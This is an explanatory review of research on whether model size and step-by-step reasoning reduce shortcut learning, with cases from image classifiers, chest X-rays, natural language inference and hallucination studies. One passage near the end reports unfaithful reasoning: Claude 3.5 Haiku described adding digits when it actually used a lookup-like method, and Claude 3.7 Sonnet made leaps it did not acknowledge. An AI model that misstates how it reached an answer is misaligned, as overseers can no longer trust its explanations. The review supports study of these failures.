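In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues studied the more common case in which a developer doesn't know the groups and so can't reweight them. They trained several kinds of network in the ordinary way, varying their depth and width. Some networks were pretrained and others started from random parameters.

Larger networks did no worse in any of these experiments. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Networks trained from scratch had about the same worst-group error whatever their size. On CelebA, size made little difference even with pretraining.

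The results are compatible because the two groups trained their networks differently. Reweighting greatly helps a small network, but this benefit disappears as the network grows. Ordinary training never provides the benefit, so making the network larger can't remove it. Sagawa and colleagues also found that, without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. A later theoretical paper, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), also ties the 2020 result to reweighting. It proves that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the loss on new data from the same source, so a developer who checks only that loss may prefer a model that relies on the correlation.

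The memorisation argument suggests why pretraining might make size useful. A network that already recognises birds well has fewer pictures left to memorise when it classifies by the bird. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, and even when their larger models did no worse than smaller ones, they often still did badly. In one comparison, their ordinarily trained model scored 39% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with a published 85% for a method that uses group labels. Both papers are also dated. They study networks that are small by current standards, with one known spurious feature and a few thousand to a few hundred thousand training examples.

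### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Geirhos and colleagues' example of a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

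They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ranked scans only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, scored 0.861. When they tested the network on each hospital separately, so that recognizing the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

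A second network, trained only to recognise the hospital, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It didn't need the metal token. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

Zech and colleagues then varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. Making this shortcut more useful in training improved the network's results on new scans from the same two hospitals but worsened them in Indiana. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new scans from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

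The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia. The hospitals also labelled their scans differently. Pooling data may also have had some benefit, since the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, although the margins of error overlap.

A shortcut can also exist within a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked at the images.

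### What the remedies need to know in advance

Most remedies only work if someone has already identified the spurious feature, and at first nobody had in the case of the Mount Sinai scanners. The remedies differ in how much data they need labeled for that feature.

Group reweighting and a refinement of it called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) both need a group label for every training example. Group DRO concentrates at each stage on the group with the highest loss. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues found that it also fails if the network can fit every training example. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. When they stopped group DRO early, before the network had memorised the exceptions, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%. Stopping ordinary training early reduced it to 25.0%. Preventing memorisation therefore helps only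 if the training also gives the exceptions more weight.

Retraining the last layer needs far fewer labels. The last layer of an image classifier weighs the features that the earlier layers have detected. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that networks detect the bird well but give it too little weight. To check, they fine-tuned a pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared against its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could still recognise the bird, even though the training pictures could not have shown that the bird mattered more than the background.

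They therefore kept the earlier layers, discarded the last one and trained a new one on a small set of pictures in which every group was equally common. Only that set needs labels for the background. In their comparison, this did about as well as group DRO:

| Method | Pictures that need a label for the spurious feature | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
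| Train once, then give more weight to the pictures the first model got wrong | A held-out set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Discard data until the groups are equal | All | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | All | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Retrain the last layer | A held-out set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The improvement comes with some loss of average accuracy. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer reduced it from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps classify most of the pictures.

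A new last layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that important features sometimes disappear before the last layer, and that using features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that last-layer retraining had limits in ImageNet classifiers, which tend to rely on texture when an object's texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%.

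Ordinary training settings also greatly affect how much a model relies on spurious correlations. The same kind of pretrained ResNet-50, with no special remedy, scored 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group in the 2019 paper and 74.9% in Kirichenko's. One influential setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features across a range of datasets and network designs, without any labels for those features.

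They trace the effect to confident mistakes. A network usually learns the background first, and large training steps quickly make it very confident. Suppose a batch has 95 ordinary pictures and five exceptions whose backgrounds suggest the wrong answer, and the network assigns a probability of 90% to the answer the background suggests. The loss on a picture is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so the ordinary pictures contribute 95 × 0.105 ≈ 10 and the exceptions 5 × 2.30 ≈ 11.5. If the network's confidence rises to 99.9%, the ordinary pictures contribute about 0.1 and the exceptions about 34.5. The exceptions now account for nearly all the loss, which has an effect similar to giving them more weight in the data.

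This works only if the training data contain exceptions. It could backfire if many labels are wrong, since a mislabelled picture produces the same kind of confident mistake as an exception.

The learning rate also complicates comparisons between model sizes. On coloured digits, where colour was the spurious feature, the gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 percentage points for a simple network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. Larger models may therefore be more sensitive to the learning rate, although these networks also differ in design. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for every network in a series, so their comparisons may partly reflect how well one learning rate suited each size.

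### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

Many current systems are vision-language models, which read both images and text. Developers usually build them on top of a language model, which has already learned from text that chickens have two legs. Almost every chicken does, so this fact is a good guide to how many legs a chicken in a picture has, but it gives the wrong answer when the picture shows a chicken with three.

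Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) tested this with counterfactual images, which are pictures altered to show something unusual. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, giving 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other game boards, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

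Five leading models of early 2025, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. When an animal had an extra leg, they counted the legs correctly for only 1.0% of the birds and 2.5% of the mammals. Across all seven kinds of task, their accuracy on the altered pictures averaged 17%, and about 76% of their answers would have been right for the unaltered pictures.

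The perfect score on unaltered pictures does not prove that the models can count, because a model can say that a chicken has two legs without counting them. Poor counting could therefore explain the errors on altered pictures, since a model that overlooks one of a dog's five legs will answer "four" even without prior knowledge of dogs. But other results suggest that prior knowledge was interfering. Printing the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the models were still partly relying on the scenery, as the much smaller classifiers had with cows and waterbirds. Letting the models reason for longer helped only up to a point.

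But knowledge from text cannot be the whole explanation. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a simple pattern, except in one cell. No model could have learned these grids beforehand, yet for the exceptional cell, the models often gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested.

A model's score also depends on the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81% and 89% on two earlier collections of pictures that contradict common knowledge. Both tests used yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%.

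Research on the problem continued in 2026 with *CounterCount*, which examined how prior knowledge biases these models' counting. Newer models have replaced the five that Vo and colleagues tested, so the results may not apply to current systems. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of size, since the five models differ in design, training data and whether they reason before answering. The highest score, 20%, went to o4-mini, which OpenAI built as a smaller, cheaper alternative to o3, another of the five.

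## Do larger language models stop relying on spurious correlations?

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though the words are the same. In MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, a hypothesis that shares its words with the premise usually follows from it, so a model can score well by counting shared words.

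In 2022 and 2023, two groups of researchers tested whether larger language models use such shortcuts less often, and reached opposite conclusions.

### Word overlap after fine-tuning

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on MNLI and then tested them on new premise-hypothesis pairs that shared many words. The hypothesis followed from the premise in only half of these pairs, so a model that judged by word overlap alone would get the other half wrong. The table shows accuracy on that other half. The "large" models have about three times as many parameters as the "base" ones.

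| Model | Passes through the training data | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| BERT | 6 | 43.5% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 9.7% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 76.8% | 92.4% |

Almost none of this showed up in ordinary testing. After one pass through the training data, the larger RoBERTa scored only about two points higher than the smaller one on standard MNLI test pairs (87.8% against 85.9%).

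Models sometimes gave up the shortcut without learning anything better. With longer training, the base version of BERT fell from 97.3% to 62.0% accuracy on the other half of the pairs, where counting words works. Its average over both halves was then about 53%, barely better than guessing, while the large version averaged about 75%.

Fewer than 0.1% of the MNLI training pairs contradict the word-counting rule, so the larger models apparently learned a lot from very few exceptions. Bandel and colleagues suspect that this ability comes from pretraining. To check, they sorted 3,000 unseen sentences by probability. The large models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4% to 8% lower than the base models' on the probable sentences and 15% to 33% lower on the improbable ones. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the same ability produced the improvement on word overlap.

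Size helped much less with paraphrases, where the models had to distinguish questions such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six passes, RoBERTa-base classified 21.9% of such misleading pairs correctly, and RoBERTa-large 23.9%. The best model, ELECTRA-large, reached 42.0%. Bandel and colleagues note that they studied a single shortcut and did most of the work about two years before the paper appeared.

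### Shortcuts in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models also learn shortcuts this way. They gave each model four labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and added the sentence "This is a shortcut" to those with one of the two labels. They added the same sentence to test texts with the other label. A model that had linked the sentence to the first label would get these wrong.

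The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four sizes of Meta's OPT model lost.

| Model | Film reviews (SST2) | Film reviews (MR) | Product reviews | Offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 21.8 | 17.5 | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 27.4 | 17.4 | 58.6 | 20.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 49.2 | 25.1 |
| OPT-13B | 33.7 | 31.2 | 34.6 | 32.2 |

The largest model lost the most accuracy on three of the four collections and the least on the fourth. Its higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, because on the SST2 reviews it ended at 62%, below the smallest model's 68%. When the trigger was a single word instead of a sentence, the largest model again lost the most on three of the four collections.

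Tang and colleagues call this an inverse scaling trend and say that it also holds for information extraction, in which a model finds a film director's name or a departure date in a text. Their figures don't support this for OPT, since the 13-billion-parameter model lost less than the 1.3-billion one in all four extraction tests. They also cite a large difference between two sizes of GPT-2, but the smaller one was already no better than chance on the reviews. The evidence for inverse scaling is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, and comes mostly from the largest OPT model on classification tasks.

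However, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also reports that larger models were more prone to shortcuts when prompted with a question alone or with a few examples. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists other shortcuts that models pick up from the examples in a prompt, including writing style and the position of text. Tang and colleagues found that Shakespearean English also worked as a trigger, and that a trigger in just one of eight examples lowered accuracy.

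A model can reason well from its examples and still follow the trigger. If every positive review in the prompt ends with the added sentence and no negative one does, the labels could depend on either the sentiment or the added sentence, and only the model's prior knowledge of words such as "positive" can favour the intended rule. A larger model should know these words better, but it is also likely to notice new patterns in its prompt more quickly, which pushes it towards the trigger.

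### Fine-tuning does not always favour larger models

The two sets of results could be compatible if larger models resist spurious correlations in fine-tuning data but not in prompts. If so, size should also help with other spurious correlations in fine-tuning data, but two newer experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence structure as a source of spurious correlations. If many geography questions share the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?", a model could learn to treat that pattern as a sign that the subject is geography. One model they tested answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

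To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact always appeared in its own grammatical pattern. They kept the wording neutral, with phrases like "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that only the grammar would indicate the kind of fact. They then fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on these statements and tested them on the same facts, written in a pattern that had been used for a different kind of fact.

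| Model | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Paraphrase, same subject | Paraphrase, another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 93% | 42% | 53% | 44% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 92% | 51% | 75% | 63% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 94% | 40% | 84% | 50% |

Switching the pattern lowered the smallest model's score by 51 points and the largest model's by 54. Larger models did much better on paraphrases about the usual subject, but the 13-billion-parameter model lost most of that advantage when the paraphrase came from another subject's pattern. Changing the meaning had less effect than changing the pattern. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, all three models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time.

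Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in models they had not trained. On a task of judging the sentiment of short posts, OLMo 2's accuracy on reworded prompts was 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't know which patterns each model had seen with which posts. Instead, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it didn't. The unfamiliar prompts are therefore ones the model had already got wrong in their original wording, so some of the gap would occur without any reliance on grammar. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training included this dataset.

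*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) covers a much wider range of sizes. The Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were all fine-tuned on the same data, which contained accidental patterns. For example, replies in Malay and Indonesian tended to be short, and maths problems with a character's backstory tended to have solutions in a particular format. All three models learned these patterns. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

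So where a model encounters a correlation doesn't explain the conflict by itself. Whether the training data contains exceptions to the correlation may explain more. MNLI contains a few pairs in which shared words are misleading, and the larger models could learn from them. In the grammar experiment, every fact of a given kind had the same pattern, so there were no exceptions to learn from. But the experiments also differ in their models and tasks, and nobody seems to have varied the number of exceptions while holding those fixed.

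### Common facts and rare ones

Results from pretraining also conflict. Researchers often measure hallucinations, which are plausible statements that a model makes up or gets wrong. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a kind of hallucination in which a common fact displaces a rarer one. In tests of pretrained models, including five from the Pythia family with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the rate of these errors rose linearly with the logarithm of model size and with the logarithm of how much more common the dominant fact was. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) also reported more of these errors in larger models after fine-tuning on unbalanced data, although it compared models of different designs.

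*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found that larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less when the training set stayed the same. Adding data raised the hallucination rate because there were more facts to memorise. On facts missing from the training data, every model's rate was at least 50%.

These studies measure different failures. A larger model can store more individual facts, which helps when it has seen a fact often enough to memorise it. Otherwise, it can only rely on what is usually true of similar cases, and a larger model may have learned those patterns more thoroughly.

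### The surname experiment

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tests what happens when a correlation offers such a fallback. The experimenters, at Tsinghua University, invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. They then tied surnames to attributes with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person gets the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise a value drawn at random from the full list. If there are K possible values, the share of people with the value their surname suggests is

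ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

With 100 possible birth cities and ρ = 0.9, for instance, about 90% of people with a given surname come from the same city, compared with only 1% at ρ = 0. The experimenters compare this correlation to the link between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces.

They trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded descriptions of each. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of them. Every statement in the training text is true of the person it describes, so if such a model makes something up, false training data can't be the reason.

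#### Detecting invented answers

The experimenters first tested whether standard detection methods could tell recalled answers from invented ones. They asked the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of imaginary people whose names differed only in the middle name. Some of the methods use the probabilities the model gives to its words, assuming it is less certain when it is guessing. Others use a probe on the model's internal activity.

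Several methods worked well at ρ = 0, but all of them got much worse as ρ rose, and by ρ = 0.9 most were of little use. The model had become confident about people who weren't in its training data, because it associated their surnames with particular cities. At high ρ, its invented answers usually matched the city assigned to the surname. The same happened when the experimenters continued pretraining SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of web text and the invented biographies.

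The effect also occurs without surnames. In another test, the experimenters linked an attribute to the wording of the question instead. Perplexity separated real from invented answers almost perfectly without this link, but failed badly when the link was strong.

#### Training the model to say "I don't know"

A common remedy for hallucination is to fine-tune a model on questions it cannot answer, with "I don't know" as the correct reply. One study did this with questions about people who were missing from the pretraining data. It then tested the models on 5,000 people who appeared in that data and 5,000 who did not. The names in both groups came from the same distribution.

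As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about strangers and invented more answers. They also got fewer questions right about people they had been trained on, almost entirely because they refused to answer, since they rarely gave wrong answers about these people. One possible explanation for both changes, which the paper doesn't test, is that when the surname already predicts most answers, training puts less pressure on the model to store each person separately, so the model distinguishes less well between known people and strangers.

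Learning to say "I don't know" about birth cities also did not lead a model to say it about employers, even when surnames predicted nothing.

#### Why size did not help

The experimenters repeated the refusal training on models with about 100 million to one billion parameters. Both recall and refusals got worse at every size as ρ increased, and the larger models did no better.

A larger network can memorise the birthplaces of more people, but not the birthplace of someone who never appeared in training. For that person, the surname is the best evidence available, and any network that predicts well will use it. If the person came from the same population as the people in the training data, the guess would be right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. The network is wrong to present this guess as a known fact, but the next-word loss in pretraining does not discourage it from doing so.

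A tenfold range of sizes is narrow, though, and one billion parameters is small by current standards, so the result doesn't rule out an improvement in much larger models.

#### GPT-5 and other large models

The experimenters couldn't set ρ for large commercial and open models. Instead, they took questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and measured how closely the names in each question were associated with the names in the model's answer. To do this, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either.

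When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered "Association for Computing Machinery" instead of the correct American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On Wikipedia, the term "computer scientist" overlaps more with the association (0.0785) than with the academy (0.0099).

The models were more confident when the association was stronger. The experimenters measured confidence in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models by asking for a rating from 1 to 5 and by counting how often ten attempts produced the same answer. For two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, they could also apply the detection methods from the first test. These methods became steadily less accurate as the association grew stronger, and most were close to chance on the fifth of the questions with the strongest association.

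This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Names can appear together on Wikipedia because the answer is right, in which case greater confidence is justified. The comparison also doesn't include models that differ only in size, so we can't use it to determine whether scale makes the problem better or worse. But it does show that the pattern isn't limited to tiny models trained on invented biographies.

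### Why good prediction can require the correlation

The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, a learner that predicts new cases well must also be confident about strangers. Each example is a point on a sphere, with a label of +1 or −1. On a fraction of the sphere close to ρ, a point's location is like an informative surname and predicts its label with 99% accuracy. On the rest, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a learner can only memorise it.

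The best prediction for a new point is the average label at that location. Where +1 is the usual label, this is

0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

It is −0.98 where −1 is usual, and 0 in the coin-toss region. The absolute value of the learner's output serves as its confidence. A detector treats any output with confidence below a threshold τ as a guess. Ideally, confidence would be above τ for the points the learner trained on and below τ for new ones.

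A learner with a very narrow kernel (a function that sets how far each training example influences its surroundings) achieves this by memorising every training point and outputting zero everywhere else. The detector then works perfectly, but the learner's output gives no information about new cases. A learner with a penalty for complexity has the opposite problem. It approaches the best prediction everywhere, so it makes confident predictions about new points in the predictable region but does not retain the individual labels in the coin-toss region.

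The main theorem concerns a learner in between, which fits every training example exactly and still predicts new ones well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, and the experimenters consider it the closest match to a language model. As the training data grow, this learner's average squared distance from the best prediction shrinks towards zero. Its output for a new point in the predictable region therefore approaches 0.98 in size and eventually exceeds any threshold τ below 0.98. In the coin-toss region its output approaches zero, so the detector still works there.

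In the predictable region, ignoring the correlation and always answering 0 gives an average squared error of 1, while answering 0.98 with the correct sign gives 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04.

The proof covers kernel regression, which describes extremely wide neural networks under particular assumptions. It applies only to detectors that use a fixed confidence threshold, so a separate record of which names appeared in training could still work in principle. "New cases" here means cases from the same distribution as the training data.

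More importantly for the question of scale, the learner in the theorem has no better evidence than the correlation. A model guessing about a stranger from their surname is in the same position, but a model comparing two sentences is not, because their meaning gives a more accurate answer than the number of words they share. A more capable model can therefore improve on word counting by using the meaning of the sentences. To improve on guessing from the surname, it would have to look the person up or respond that the answer is unknown.

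### What a benchmark score can hide

Larger models' rising scores on tests such as MNLI are evidence that they read sentences better only if those scores depend on meaning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, checked how far they do by removing all the nouns from the test sentences. "The committee never approved the budget" becomes "The never approved the". A person can hardly tell whether this follows from a premise that has also lost its nouns. But "never" is still a clue that the two sentences contradict each other, because the people who wrote MNLI often used a negation when they had to write a hypothesis that contradicts the premise.

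They tested eight large language models, along with older fine-tuned ones, on MNLI and on ANLI, a later collection whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer such clues. For each system they calculated how much of its accuracy above chance remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

MNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing would get 33.3% right. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, for example, scored 89.3% on normal MNLI pairs and had an R of 70, so it got about 72% right on pairs without any nouns.

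Every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI, and 14% and 19% on ANLI. The larger version was ten percentage points more accurate on normal ANLI pairs, but it gained about as much from the leftover clues in MNLI as the smaller one did.

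#### Clues or memory?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little evidence that the models had remembered MNLI's answers from pretraining, which they could have done because the dataset is old and widely copied. They searched OLMo's public training data for passages from the tests. Removing nouns hurt performance at least as much on pairs whose premise appeared in that data as on pairs whose premise did not.

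Clues in the hypothesis explain more. A simple program that saw the hypothesis but not the premise got 54.3% of the MNLI pairs right. Without nouns, three of the open models lost less accuracy on the pairs this program got right than on the others. When the researchers instead kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", those three models lost more accuracy on the pairs the program got right.

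The best evidence comes from 368 new pairs based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for most of these pairs, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid the known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs written to avoid clues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs written to avoid clues. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the new pairs had only one human checker and the hypotheses written to avoid clues were longer.

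The models can evidently draw the inference without shortcuts, since they got 93% to 98% of the new pairs without clues right when the sentences were intact. But when a test rewards inference and shortcuts equally, the score doesn't show which one a model used. A model that does well on damaged input may be using a shortcut, or it may know enough to answer without the missing words. In a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with no evidence passage, probably because they already knew the answers.

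Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, was the only exception to this pattern. It kept 43% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though the researchers tested it on only about 400 pairs from each task.

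## Does longer reasoning help a model reject a spurious correlation?

Each step a reasoning model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next step, which gives it a chance to check its first guess. Suppose it has to decide whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" implies "The professor recommended the bankers". If it answers immediately, it may answer yes just because the sentences share words, but if it first writes down that the manager did the recommending, it can easily conclude that the answer is no.

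The reasoning steps can also support the wrong answer. When Google's Gemini-Pro reasoned about this pair, it wrote that the two sentences were "syntactically identical" and concluded that the second followed from the first.

### Step-by-step prompting and six kinds of shortcut

That example comes from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, which introduced a test collection called Shortcut Suite in 2024. It covers six shortcuts in natural language inference:

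| Shortcut | How the test works |
|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The hypothesis uses only words from the premise |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, such as "the student waited" from "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" |
| Negation | The hypothesis ends with an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" |
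| Position | Phrases such as "and red is red" pad the start or end of a sentence |
| Style | The premise is in biblical English |

In the first three tests, half the hypotheses do not follow from their premises, and a model that relies on the shortcut gets those wrong. The next table shows accuracy on those hypotheses for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with three solved examples in the prompt. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step.

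| Model | Overlap, direct | Overlap, steps | Subsequence, direct | Subsequence, steps | Constituent, direct | Constituent, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.3% | 34.9% | 59.5% | 37.7% | 33.1% | 42.1% |
| 13B | 48.5% | 51.1% | 12.4% | 37.2% | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| 70B | 3.6% | 66.2% | 3.1% | 54.0% | 1.6% | 38.4% |

When the models answered directly, the larger ones did much worse. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did best on two of the three tests. Part of the change is in how readily it answered "yes". Without the steps, it said almost every hypothesis followed, so its average over both halves was about 51%. The steps raised that average to between 59% and 72%, a real improvement but a smaller one than it appears from the table. The solved examples in the step-by-step prompts also included analyses written by GPT-4, which may have helped.

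Without solved examples, the effect of size was less regular. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worst on two of the three tests, and the largest model did slightly better than the smallest on all three. The effect was clearer in Llama 3, whose accuracy on constituent pairs where the shortcut fails fell from 40.1% at 8 billion parameters to 11.1% at 70 billion when it answered directly, but rose from 68.6% to 71.6% when it reasoned in steps. However, the steps also made the larger model reject many valid inferences, lowering its accuracy on those from 83.9% to 48.5%.

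Reasoning didn't make models less susceptible to every shortcut. With solved examples, it raised the largest Llama 2's accuracy by 13 percentage points on ordinary pairs, by about the same amount on pairs with added negations, and by less on the position and style tests. The gap between its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on these tests therefore stayed about the same for negations and widened for position and style. Without solved examples, reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0% to 94.0% on the misleading constituent pairs but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on the misleading subsequences.

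No published study seems to have repeated Shortcut Suite on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers strengthens causal links in the reasoning and weakens spurious ones. But Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study, gained about as much from the leftover clues in MNLI as some models that answered directly.

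Reasoning may help more when the prompt includes a warning about misleading features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested three vision-language models on pictures with such features. Ordinary step-by-step prompting made no significant difference, and accuracy with it was between 38.2% and 48.8%. When the models were told to first describe any potentially misleading features and then ignore them, accuracy was between 52.5% and 58.1%.

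### A sensible explanation can hide a shortcut

Better answers after reasoning don't prove that the written steps produced them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

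Such gaps can recur on the same problems. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 26 new attempts at questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, had answered correctly through an illogical leap it did not acknowledge. Of the new attempts, 17 contained such a leap again.

Changing the input is therefore a safer way to detect a shortcut than reading the explanation. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without a hint in the prompt. It counts the reasoning as a shortcut if the model is right only with the hint, however plausible the steps look.

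### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence against longer reasoning. They tested nine reasoning models on tasks designed to show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer. Three tasks asked the model to count one or two things in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics, irrelevant code, or wording that resembled a famous paradox. The other two were predicting students' grades and solving logic puzzles with many clues.

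The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two main ways. In the first, they gave the Claude and open-weight models a budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt and told them to use all of it, and they ran OpenAI's models at the low, medium and high reasoning settings. In the second, they set no budget in the prompt, took five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest and longest.

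| Task | Clearly worse with a larger budget | Worse in their longer answers with no budget |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, irrelevant mathematics | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | The same three, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 |
| Counting, irrelevant code | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
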